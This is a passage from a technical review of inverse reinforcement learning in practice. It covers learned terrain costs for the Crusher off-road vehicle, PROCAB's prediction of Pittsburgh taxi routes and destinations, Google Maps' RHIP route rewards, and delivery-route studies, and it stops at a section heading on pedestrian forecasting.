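Silver and colleagues timed both approaches on a site of two square kilometers. The manual method took 40 minutes to label examples of different kinds of ground and another 20 to set a cost for each kind. Drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes. They then compared the planner's routes with other routes drawn by people, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst score. The manual map scored 0.56 and the learned map 0.43. When LEARCH was limited to the same five kinds of ground the engineers used, it scored 0.52. Less than a third of the improvement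 therefore came from choosing better costs for the same categories. The rest came from using the raw measurements, which people could hardly have tuned by hand.

Two field tests compared the maps on the vehicle itself. Crusher drove each course once with a learned map and once with a manual one, and its onboard system added up the cost of the ground it actually crossed:

| Course and map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
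|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, manual | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, manual | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2–3% farther but accumulated 23% less onboard cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. The measure is reasonably fair, because engineers had tuned the onboard costs by hand, without using the learned maps. Still, it estimates risk rather than counting accidents, and two courses are a small sample.

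LEARCH became the team's default way of making these maps in 2007 and 2008. Crusher drove more than 600 kilometers with them in tests that the program's sponsor monitored, and hundreds more in other tests. The courses were up to 20 kilometers long, at sites across the continental United States. By the standards set out at the start, this was a field trial, though an unusually long one.

### Crusher's onboard costs

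The onboard cost function was the harder test for IRL because the manual version was already very good. Over more than three years, engineers had recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 changes to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. To provide demonstrations for the learned version, Crusher's safety operators drove the vehicle by remote control for about three kilometers, which took a few hours spread over several months. The team stored the raw sensor data, so after any change to the perception software it could recompute the features and relearn the costs without another demonstration.

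Human drivers gave imperfect demonstrations. An expert crossing uniform grass may swing wider around a tree than necessary. The longer path has a higher total cost at any positive cost for grass, so LEARCH keeps lowering the cost of grass and spoils what it has learned from other examples. The researchers fixed this by giving equal total weight to the labels that raise costs and the labels that lower them. They also let the algorithm replace the expert's path with the lowest-cost one in a narrow corridor around it, which smooths out small errors.

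A log also records only what an expert did, not what the expert was planning. If a driver heads into a dead end and turns around on seeing it, the turn looks planned from the start. Silver and colleagues automatically removed such moments when they conflicted with the rest of the drive. In one test, removing about 10% of the moments slightly improved predictions on other drives.

They compared the manual costs with three learned versions over more than 150 kilometers, with 295 trips between waypoints for each. The versions differed in the planner that LEARCH used during training. Crusher had a global planner, which ignored the vehicle's turning limits, and a local planner, which chose among a small set of feasible movements:

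| Cost function | Average commanded speed | Average motor current | Safety stops per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3.24 m/s | 7.53 A | 2.7 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 m/s | 7.11 A | 5.4 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 7.35 A | 3.4 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 7.02 A | 3.0 |

The first learned version drove too aggressively and needed twice as many safety stops as the manual one. Training used the global planner, which can swerve around anything, so a modest cost was enough to keep it away from an obstacle. The local planner has fewer options, so it needs a higher cost to avoid the same obstacle. A learned cost function is fitted to a particular planner as well as to the expert's preferences, and it can become unsafe when engineers move it to another planner.

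For the last version, the team first replaced each demonstration with the closest movement that the local planner could make. Crusher then drove faster than with the manual costs, backed up less and drew less current. Silver and colleagues describe this version as seemingly just as safe, since the difference in safety stops was not statistically significant. But with only eight or nine stops per version, one could still be twice as dangerous as the other, so equal safety is much less well established than the saving in expert time.

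### Driving style and deep cost maps

Crusher's learned costs applied to terrain but not to the vehicle's movements, such as how sharply it turned. *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (Silver, 2010) extended the method to driving styles and tested it on several robots. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) compared learned preferences with hand-tuned ones, in simulation and on a real vehicle, and reported that the learned ones produced better driving and took less of the expert's time.

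At Oxford, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues aimed to remove the hand-designed features. In work published in 2016 and 2017, they used maximum entropy IRL to train a deep neural network that turns laser scans directly into a map of costs. According to *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning*, Wulfmeier's summary of the resulting thesis, the data covered 120 kilometers of driving by 13 people over a year, divided into 25,000 trajectories. The learned maps were better than manual cost functions at identifying where a vehicle could drive and predicting where people drove. They also performed well when the researchers simulated badly calibrated sensors.

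The study used recorded data, and Wulfmeier notes that the method is poorly suited to places where things move. It plans an entire trajectory from the initial scan, so it can't respond to a pedestrian who steps out a second later.

### From learned footholds to simulated falls

Research on legged robots has since shifted mostly to training them to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Engineers write the rewards by hand, typically for moving at the requested speed, staying upright and saving energy. A simulated robot that steps on a bad foothold slips or falls and loses reward, so it can learn to avoid such footholds without an expert to point them out.

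Simulation helps less with the choices Crusher faced. Silver and colleagues noted that a simulator can predict whether a vehicle will tip over on a slope, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept for a shorter route. Demonstrations remain one way to make that decision. The evidence for them from LittleDog, Crusher and the Oxford cost maps consists of field trials and studies of recorded data, not operational use.

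## Predicting the routes and destinations of Pittsburgh taxi drivers

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) at Carnegie Mellon applied maximum entropy IRL to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The group, which included Bagnell, one of the inventors of maximum margin planning, inferred a cost function from people doing their jobs, whereas the cost functions for LittleDog and Crusher were learned from experts who were deliberately teaching a robot. They called their model PROCAB, for Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior. In the companion paper that introduced maximum entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues used the same trips to compare it with earlier IRL methods.

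The group envisioned a navigation device that would recommend the routes an experienced taxi driver would choose and warn of trouble ahead, even if nobody had entered a destination. Because the quality of a recommended route is hard to measure, they instead tested predictions of the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip still under way. All three tests used recorded data, and PROCAB did not guide any drivers.

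The researchers had reason to think that drivers want more than speed. An earlier study had found that only 35% of 2,517 trips by 102 drivers followed the fastest route according to a commercial planner. The researchers also showed 21 students a map of a familiar trip with seven possible routes. No route was the favorite of more than eight students, and 15 changed their choice depending on the time of day or the weather.

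### From GPS readings to trips

The taxi drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. For 12 weeks they carried GPS loggers, which recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds while the taxi was moving. The traces cover over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. The group's MDP has more than 300,000 road segments as states and over 900,000 moves from one segment to the next as actions.

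A GPS reading can land on the wrong street. To match the readings to roads, the group used a particle filter, which simulates many vehicles on the road network, each one a guess at where the taxi is. The filter moves the simulated vehicles at plausible speeds and keeps mainly those that stay close to the readings. It soon drops a vehicle on the wrong parallel street, because the taxi turns onto a road that the vehicle cannot reach.

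The group then cut each trace into trips wherever the taxi had barely moved for a while. This is difficult with taxis, because letting out a passenger may take no longer than waiting at a traffic light. Some recorded destinations may therefore be stops at red lights, which no model could have predicted well. Of the roughly 13,000 trips this produced, the group discarded about 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. This probably helped the model a little, since it assumes that drivers are trying to get somewhere.

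### Roads, turns and time of day

The companion paper describes each route with 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. The learned weights are easy to interpret once converted to seconds. For example, each additional road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds, whatever the segment's length.

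PROCAB added three kinds of features:

- Copies of the basic features that apply only at certain times, with five periods of the day and a split between weekdays and weekends. A mile of interstate in the morning rush hour could therefore have a different cost from a mile at night.
- Reports of accidents, congestion and closures, updated every 15 minutes.
- A separate feature for every road segment, to account for anything about a road that the map leaves out.

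With this many weights, a model can fit the training trips almost perfectly but predict new ones badly, so the group penalized large weights. They had also asked the drivers what influenced their routes. The drivers rated accidents and construction highest, followed closely by sporting events, which the model left out.

The group fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so PROCAB describes the habits of a typical Pittsburgh taxi driver rather than those of any individual.

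### Predicting turns and routes

For turns, the main competitors were Markov models, which look up what drivers did before in the same situation and predict the most common choice. One version defined the situation by the roads the taxi had just used, and another by its destination. The group tested all the models on 55,725 decisions at intersections where the driver had a real choice:

| Method | Turns predicted correctly |
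|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% |
| Markov model, destination | 85.8% |
| Markov model, recent roads | 86.2% |
| PROCAB without time of day or traffic | 91.0% |
| PROCAB with both | 93.2% |

PROCAB made about half as many errors as the best Markov model, probably in large part because it could use the taxi's destination. The destination-based Markov model did best when the group treated the whole map as a single destination, which meant ignoring where the taxi was going. When they divided the map into four million cells, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, because hardly any past trips had passed the same intersection on the way to the same cell. PROCAB doesn't need matching trips, because it can use the same road costs to predict a route to any address.

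For whole routes, the group gave each model the start and the destination and measured how much of the driver's actual route it predicted:

| Test and method | Average distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Companion paper: fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Companion paper: maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Companion paper: turn-by-turn IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Companion paper: maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |
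| PROCAB paper: best Markov model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| PROCAB paper: fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| PROCAB paper: PROCAB | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Every IRL method predicted drivers' routes better than the fastest-route model did, and the differences among the IRL methods were smaller. Maximum entropy IRL matched about 10 percentage points more routes than the fastest-route model and about two points more than turn-by-turn IRL, which scores each turn by the best route that follows it.

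PROCAB's 61% is higher still, but it used time of day, traffic reports and a weight for every road, and it trained on 80% of the trips, versus 20% in the companion paper. It is unclear from the results how much each of these contributed. The fastest-route model was also a fairly weak baseline. It estimated travel times from each road's speed category and length, without traffic reports, so a planner with live traffic data would have been a harder test.

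The maximum entropy model had a clearer advantage in the probabilities it assigned. On average, it gave the route the driver took nearly three times the probability that turn-by-turn IRL did. Maximum margin planning assigns no probabilities, so it could not have been used in the same way for the third task.

### Inferring a destination by Bayes' rule

Suppose we have watched the first part of a trip and want to know where it will end. Bayes' rule gives:

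P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(path so far | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," so the results must be scaled to sum to one. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of each destination before we see any of the route. The other term is the probability that a driver heading for that goal would begin this way.

The maximum entropy model supplies the second term, since it gives each complete route a probability of exp(reward) / Z. Here we write Z(start to goal), to show which routes the sum covers. We need the total probability of the routes that begin with the path we have seen. Each of them consists of that path and some continuation, so its exponential is exp(reward of the path so far) × exp(reward of the continuation). Adding up all the continuations gives exp(reward of the path so far) × Z(here to goal). The full formula is therefore:

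P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(reward of the path so far) × Z(here to goal) / Z(start to goal)

The reward of the path so far is the same for every destination, so it cancels when we compare destinations, and both papers leave it out. We can compute the values of Z for every possible destination with two passes over the map, one from the starting point and one from the current position.

For example, take a driver who is going either to the hospital or to the airport and has spent 5 units of cost so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Z include only the best route:

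| | Hospital | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cost of the best route from the start | 9 | 8 |
| Cost so far, plus the best route from here | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Extra cost of having come this way | 0 | 3 |
| exp(−extra cost) | 1 | 0.050 |
| Prior × exp(−extra cost) | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Probability after seeing the path | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The driver is still on a best route to the hospital but has added three units of unnecessary cost to a trip to the airport. Each unit divides the odds of a destination by about 2.7, so three are enough to overturn prior odds of four to one in favor of the airport.

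Using only the best route overstates the hospital's probability if there are other good ways to get there. Suppose a second route to the hospital also has a cost of 9 but starts down a different road. A driver going to the hospital would then start the way this one did only half the time, and the hospital's probability would fall to about 0.72. The real calculation therefore sums over many routes.

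The formula assumes that a detour is evidence about the destination, so a driver who goes out of the way to buy fuel will appear to be heading somewhere else.

### How well it found the destination

The group tested destination prediction on 1,881 trips, without telling the models how much of each trip was over. For comparison, they used a Markov model and a version of Predestination, a system from Microsoft Research. These are the errors in kilometers, using the best version of each method at each point:

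| Share of the trip seen | Markov model | Predestination | PROCAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

PROCAB's lead over Predestination is substantial early in the trip, then disappears until near the end. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues likewise later described PROCAB, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, as somewhat better only when the first 10–30% or as much as 90% of the trip is known. The comparison also slightly understates Predestination's performance, because the group replaced its detailed prior with the simpler one they used for PROCAB.

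Most of PROCAB's early results came from predicting the probability-weighted average of all possible destinations. When it instead predicted the single most likely destination after 10% of the trip, its error was 11.2 kilometers rather than 6.7. An average is a safe guess, but it may lie halfway between two likely destinations, such as a hospital and an airport, so it would be little help to a device that has to warn a driver about a particular road.

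Even with 90% of the trip known, the best prediction of the destination was about three kilometers off. Taxi drivers' destinations are especially hard to predict because passengers choose them. Ziebart and colleagues expected destinations to be significantly easier to predict for ordinary drivers, who visit fewer places, but routes to be somewhat harder.

### Counting past trips

In *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) recorded 7,335 trips by 169 ordinary drivers, nearly all of them in the Seattle area, and divided the map into squares one kilometer wide. The system starts by counting how often a driver's past trips ended in each square. Because people also visit new places, it moves some of the probability to squares near past destinations and some to the kinds of land where trips usually end, such as commercial districts.

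Predestination then compares the trip so far with an efficient route to each square:

efficiency = (travel time from start to goal − travel time from here to goal) / time spent so far

If the costs in the example above were minutes, the trip would have an efficiency of (9 − 4)/5 = 1 for the hospital and (8 − 6)/5 = 0.4 for the airport. The system looks up how common each value was on recorded trips and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. PROCAB's method is similar, but it learns what drivers care about, while Predestination always measures a route by its travel time. Predestination also doesn't predict which roads the driver will take.

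Krumm and Horvitz's full system predicted a driver's destination with a median error of three kilometers halfway through a trip. The error was about five kilometers when they used only counts of earlier destinations, and two kilometers when the system had a nearly complete record of the places the driver went. That record included trips made after the day of the test, so the two-kilometer result shows what a long history could achieve. The counting method ignored the route so far as well as new destinations, and both omissions contributed to its larger error.

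Counts work better for the narrower problem of predicting which address near the drop-off point a rider is going to. Uber (2014) studied this with data from over 3,000 riders in San Francisco. The company combined the rider's own past destinations, those of all riders and the number of online reviews of local businesses, then adjusted for the time of day and for how far people in each zip code usually walk after being dropped off. The model picked the exact address 74% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the nearest one. An inferred reward would have added little, because the drive was already over and the route gives almost no information about which door on the block the rider will enter.

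Counting past trips is enough when drivers repeat trips that have been recorded. Inferred preferences are more useful when a driver uses roads or heads for places that rarely appear in the record, or when a road closes and the planner has to find another route. They do not replace counting altogether, because predicting a destination with Bayes' rule still requires a prior, and PROCAB took its prior from past trips.

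The evidence that PROCAB works on unfamiliar roads is also somewhat indirect. The researchers tested it on new trips by the same drivers in the same city, and did not hold out a neighborhood or a driver to see how well the weights transferred. The weights for individual road segments cannot transfer to another city, although those for types of road and turn could.

### A patent and a change of method

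Carnegie Mellon applied for a patent on the method in October 2009 and received it in July 2013. *System, method and device for predicting navigational decision-making behavior* proposes turn signals that switch on automatically, hybrid engines that adjust before a hill, and advertisements chosen for the predicted route. The main claim covers a device that finds other drivers who behave like the current one and uses their data. The 2008 study pooled data from all 25 drivers, so it did not test this. There is no sign that PROCAB was used in a product.

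Other researchers took up the idea of learning drivers' preferences. In *Navigation Made Personal* (2016), Delling, Goldberg, Krumm and colleagues inferred each driver's preferences from GPS traces. Their method could handle a continent-sized road network and was efficient enough to run on a device in the car, which would keep the traces private.

Destination prediction moved to neural networks that infer no reward. In a 2015 contest, 381 teams predicted where taxis in Porto, Portugal, were going, with 1.7 million rides as training data. *Artificial Neural Networks Applied to Taxi Destination Prediction* (De Brébisson, Simon and colleagues, 2015) describes the winning entry. Its network took the first five and last five GPS points of the trip so far, along with the time, the taxi and any information about the client. It assigned a weight to each of 3,392 common destinations and predicted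 their weighted average, without a road map or planner. On a test set larger than the contest's, with nearly 20,000 trips, its average error was 2.8 kilometers. A network that used the whole path so far reduced this to 2.6.

The contest supplied over a hundred times as many trips as the Pittsburgh study, so it mattered much less that few past trips matched the current one exactly. That shortage of exact matches had favored PROCAB over Markov models. The winning network predicted a weighted average of known destinations, which can never fall outside the area they enclose. Rossi, Barlacchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Taxi Drivers' Behaviour for the Next Destination Prediction*, avoided this limitation with a network that outputs coordinates directly. *Destination Prediction Based on Partial Trajectory Data* (2020) reports average errors of 1.43 kilometers in Porto and 1.3 kilometers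 in San Francisco.

Recent systems first train a general model of trajectories and then adapt it to several tasks, including destination prediction. *TrajMamba* (2025) turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the destination. It improved on an earlier model's coordinate predictions by more than 45% on one dataset and 26% on another. *TraveL* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its error in Porto was 0.67 kilometers, compared with 0.75 for an older method.

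These errors are much smaller than PROCAB's, but the tests were much easier. TrajMamba receives all but the last five points of the trip, and TraveL receives at least half of it. PROCAB's advantage was clearest in the first fifth of a trip, which neither test covers.

IRL has kept a larger role in predicting routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) lists it as a current approach, alongside neural networks that predict a route as a sequence of roads. Tran and colleagues cite recent work that learns rewards with neural networks and predicts routes to destinations absent from the training data. Researchers have since applied the destination formula to pedestrians. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies IRL to route preferences on a road network with 200 million states.

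## Route recommendation in Google Maps

PROCAB inferred road costs for Pittsburgh from the trips of 25 taxi drivers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google inferred road costs for the worldwide network to recommend routes. Their MDP has 200 million states, roughly 600 times as many as PROCAB's, and they trained on 110 million trips by car or by two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters.

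Google Maps engineers had already hand-tuned a cost formula that combined predicted travel time with penalties for features drivers tend to dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Hartert, Barnes and Abueg (2021) explain in *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a formula is hard to complete because its designers may not know everything that matters to a cyclist or a truck driver, and people are not fully aware of what influences their own choice of route.

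In their early design, a routing engine proposes several routes for each recorded trip, and the algorithm adjusts the costs to favor the one closest to the route the person took. The engine then proposes new routes using the adjusted costs, and the cycle repeats. The later study rejected a simpler version, re-ranking the roughly five routes that Google Maps returns for a request, because the route the driver wanted was often not among them.

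### Why Google learned a reward instead of a policy

Direct imitation would have avoided the repeated planning that makes IRL slow. But the correct turn at an intersection depends on the driver's destination, so a policy has to cover every destination. If the policy were stored as tables, each destination would need its own table with an entry for every possible turn on the map, and there would be 200 million tables. A neural network could be much smaller, but Google would have to run it at every step of every recommended route, and the average recorded car trip crossed about 100 road segments.

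The reward for each turn is the same whatever the destination, so Google can run the reward model once for the whole map, store the results and answer each request with an ordinary route search. It can also use the stored rewards to prepare shortcuts in advance, known as contraction hierarchies, which let the search skip most minor roads. According to *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), this greatly reduces the delay and cost of serving a route.

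The study used fixed travel-time predictions based on historical traffic because engineering constraints kept the researchers from using Google's dynamic ones. The researchers also used the same rewards for every driver in a region and left personalization to future work.

### Making the road network manageable

The features of the whole road network would not fit in the training processors' fast memory, so the researchers divided the world into regions, assigned each trip to one region and trained a separate reward model for each region in parallel. They joined the regional rewards into one map. A region could not be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end.

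The researchers also tested how well a model trained in one region predicted trips in another, which the Pittsburgh study did not do. Accuracy fell. They took this as evidence that preferences differ by region, and decided against training a model in a small area and using it worldwide.

Within each region, they compressed the road graph in two ways:

- **Splitting.** The software reserves the same number of slots at every intersection, enough for the one with the most exits. Splitting the few large intersections into several small ones leaves fewer slots empty.
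- **Merging.** Where a road has only one possible continuation, the driver has no decision to make, so the two segments can become one.

In a test graph, splitting reduced the slots per intersection from 4.9 to 3, and merging removed about a third of the states. Together they made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Planning in detail for ten steps

Maximum margin planning is fast because it needs only the best route, but it copes poorly with noisy trips. Maximum entropy IRL is more robust but much slower. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which plans probabilistically for the first H steps and takes the shortest path after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

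1. Find the best route from every point on the map to the trip's destination under the current rewards. The reward of that route is the point's initial value.
2. Update all the values H times. Each time, a point's new value is the logarithm of a sum over the roads leaving it, in which each road contributes exp(its reward + the old value at its far end).
3. Convert the values into a probability for each turn.
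4. From every point along the recorded trip, calculate which roads a driver would be expected to use by following these probabilities for H steps and the best route from there on.
5. Repeat the calculation, but make the first turn the one the driver actually took.
6. Raise the rewards of roads that are more common in step 5 than in step 4, and lower the rewards of roads that are less common.

Three older algorithms are special cases of RHIP. With H = 0, RHIP has no probabilistic part and becomes maximum margin planning, provided that the reward includes the margin. With H = 1, it becomes Bayesian IRL, which evaluates each turn by the best route that follows it. With an infinite horizon, it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

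In the earlier example, three routes are equally good and two of them begin on the same road. With H = 0, the model predicts just one route. With H = 1, it gives half the probability to the route that starts on its own road, and with an infinite horizon it gives each route a third. With H = 10, each route also gets a third if the two overlapping routes separate within the first ten steps. If they separate later, the model treats them as a single option and gives half to the other route.

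Ordinary maximum entropy IRL also trained 16% faster, and was just as accurate, when the researchers started it from shortest-path values. The original version starts with information only at the destination, and each update spreads it by one road segment, so distant points need many updates before they have any estimate.

A finite horizon also keeps the sum over all routes, Z, from becoming infinite, which can happen when routes contain loops. Suppose every intersection has two onward roads, each with a cost of c. Adding a segment doubles the number of possible routes but multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c). If c is less than ln 2, about 0.69, the longer routes outweigh the shorter ones and Z is infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw this kind of instability when rewards came close to zero, and had to choose starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully to manage it.

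Of the horizons the researchers tested, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. It trained faster because ten updates are far fewer than a long trip would otherwise need. The researchers suggest it was more accurate because people consider many options for the next stretch of road and only approximate the rest. An average car trip covered 9.7 kilometers in about 100 segments, so ten segments are about a kilometer, or somewhat more after merging. The researchers did not separately test their explanation for the accuracy, and the gain over other horizons was very small.

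### How much the routes improved

Training the worldwide driving model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor (GPU). The main test was how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. Planning by travel time alone matched 38.9% of driving trips worldwide. Google's hand-tuned penalties raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned version.

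Exact match is a strict measure, since a route that differs by even one segment counts as a failure. The average overlap between the recommended and recorded routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The gains also varied by city, from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto among those shown in the conference version of *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*.

Because worldwide training took so much computation, the researchers compared their options in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila, Nottingham and Orlando. These are the results for different reward models, all trained with RHIP except the first two:

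| Costs used by the planner | Driving: exact match | Driving: overlap | Two-wheelers: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate weight for each road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and segment weights | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% |

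For driving, learning the weights in a simple sum instead of tuning them by hand gained 2.8 percentage points, and the largest reward model gained another 4.8. Nearly two-thirds of the total improvement came from the more detailed reward, mostly from giving each road segment its own weight. The neural network alone gained less than one point over the sum with learned weights.

For two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24%. The team had no worldwide data on two-wheelers, so this figure comes from the test areas, although Barnes calls it global. The hand-tuned penalties were also a weak baseline for two-wheelers, since they matched slightly fewer trips than travel time alone.

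The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less, except that maximum margin planning fell behind. With the largest reward model, the results were:

| Algorithm | Horizon | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning (LEARCH version) | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | finite, tuned | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | infinite | 50.1% | 54.9% |

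The main argument for RHIP is its speed. For driving, it beat the next-best algorithm by 0.23 percentage points, a relative gain of about 0.4%. If the two algorithms were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 5% of the time for driving and 12% of the time for two-wheelers. The researchers call both differences statistically significant. That is generous by the usual 5% standard, but they argue that their test is conservative because both algorithms were tested on the same trips.

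### Preferences and map errors

The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them weights for individual road segments. PROCAB also had a weight for every segment, but Google had far more trips to estimate them from. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights keeps a segment's weight at zero unless changing it improves the fit to the trips enough to outweigh the penalty.

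Many of the largest weights correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so the planner sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the algorithm raised the segment's reward enough to offset the error. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the algorithm gave it a large negative weight.

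These corrections are useful to drivers, but they are not preferences. Drivers in Nottingham used that segment because it was open, not because they had an unusual liking for it. The 7.6-point gain in the test cities therefore reflects both drivers' preferences and corrections to map errors, and the researchers do not estimate how much each contributed. A city with an accurate map might gain less. The segment weights could also become outdated when a gate closes or a road reopens.

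The team divided two weeks of trips by date into training and evaluation sets. If roadworks made a road unpopular throughout both periods, learning to avoid that road would improve the model's score but mislead drivers once the work was finished. The test shows that the rewards predict trips on the same roads a few days apart, but not how long those rewards remain accurate.

### Trips made with navigation switched on

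The team's trip data came from people navigating with Google Maps. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, the company records such a trip from shortly after the user taps Start until arrival. Most of these drivers had therefore just seen a route that Google recommended, and many presumably followed it.

Hartert and colleagues reason that users as a group tend to take optimal routes, so choosing one route over others is a sign of its quality. This assumption is weaker when drivers follow an app, because their trips also reflect the app's recommendations. Suppose Google Maps avoids a certain left turn and its users go around the block as directed. An IRL algorithm would infer that they dislike the turn.

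Google has since shown that its suggestions affect where people drive. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities, in which Google Maps alternated between its normal routing and a version that penalized about 100 congested road segments in each city. On days with the penalty, traffic moved to other roads and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. An algorithm trained on those days would have inferred that drivers disliked the targeted roads, although their preferences had not changed.

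However, the recorded trips are not just copies of the old recommendations. The hand-tuned formula matched only 43% of them, but it would have matched nearly all if drivers had always followed routes calculated with exactly that formula. On the other trips, drivers probably left the suggested route deliberately, chose an alternative, or followed a route that Google had calculated with live traffic.

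It is hard to tell whether this overstates or understates the reported gain. Old recommendations may have put more of the baseline's routes into the data, which would make the baseline look better than it is and the improvement look smaller. But the real app used information that the baseline formula lacked, and the learned model may have scored well partly by reproducing the app's behavior. Trips from drivers who saw no recommendation would help separate these effects, though such drivers may differ from navigation users in other ways.

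The researchers also removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. This makes sense for training, but it excludes some of the trips that departed furthest from an efficient route. The accuracy figures apply to the trips that remained.

### What Google has disclosed about live use

A randomized experiment with users would avoid much of this problem. Barnes reports that the largest reward model produced "intuitive wins" in live A/B experiments, in which different users receive different versions of the service. The post gives the Nottingham gate as an example but gives no figures for travel time, complaints or how often drivers left the suggested route.

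*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* states that the final rewards "are used to serve online routing requests" and that the team successfully applied the method in Google Maps. This is good evidence that learned rewards reached real users, unlike PROCAB's or Crusher's costs. But Google has not published what share of requests used the learned rewards, how long they stayed in use or whether they replaced the hand-tuned costs everywhere. The 16% and 24% gains come from recorded trips and do not measure the benefit to live users.

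When Arora and Kreidieh ran their experiment, Google Maps still chose routes by adding up costs for road segments. They do not mention IRL, so the costs they changed could have been learned or written by hand. Because costs were stored by segment, the company could change how a whole city's traffic was routed by adjusting about 100 segments, without retraining a policy.

The experiment also differed from IRL in its goal, which was to improve traffic for everyone. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. A reward inferred from individual trips can make such a shortcut look attractive, because each driver chose it. Arora and Kreidieh's change altered recommendations for fewer than 2% of trips and slightly raised speeds across all affected roads, including those that received extra traffic.

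### Food couriers and delivery vans

Delivery companies have a similar problem, because their workers often know things that the routing software does not. In *Integrating Dijkstra's algorithm into deep inverse reinforcement learning for food delivery route planning* (2020), Liu, Jiang and colleagues studied couriers in China who ride electric bikes. On most orders, the couriers did not take the route the system recommended. The researchers used a neural network to infer the couriers' preferences from GPS records. Like RHIP with H = 0, their method replaced the slower planning step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search. Because the couriers often departed from the recommended routes, these records reveal more about their own preferences than trips on which everyone follows the app.

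Delivery drivers choose the order of their stops as well as the roads between them. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to predict the stop sequences of experienced drivers from thousands of Amazon's historical routes. The shortest route is often a poor prediction because drivers also consider factors such as parking and how the van is loaded.

Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) later applied inverse optimization, a close relative of IRL, to the same data. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, they assume that each driver minimizes an unknown cost function, and they adjust that function until a route optimizer reproduces the recorded sequences. Their score would have placed second among the 48 models in the contest's final round.

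The winning team, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, looked for regularities in the order of stops in the historical routes, turned these into constraints, and searched for short tours with penalties for breaking the constraints. They did not infer a general cost function. Both results come from recorded data.

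## Forecasting where pedestrians and vehicles will go

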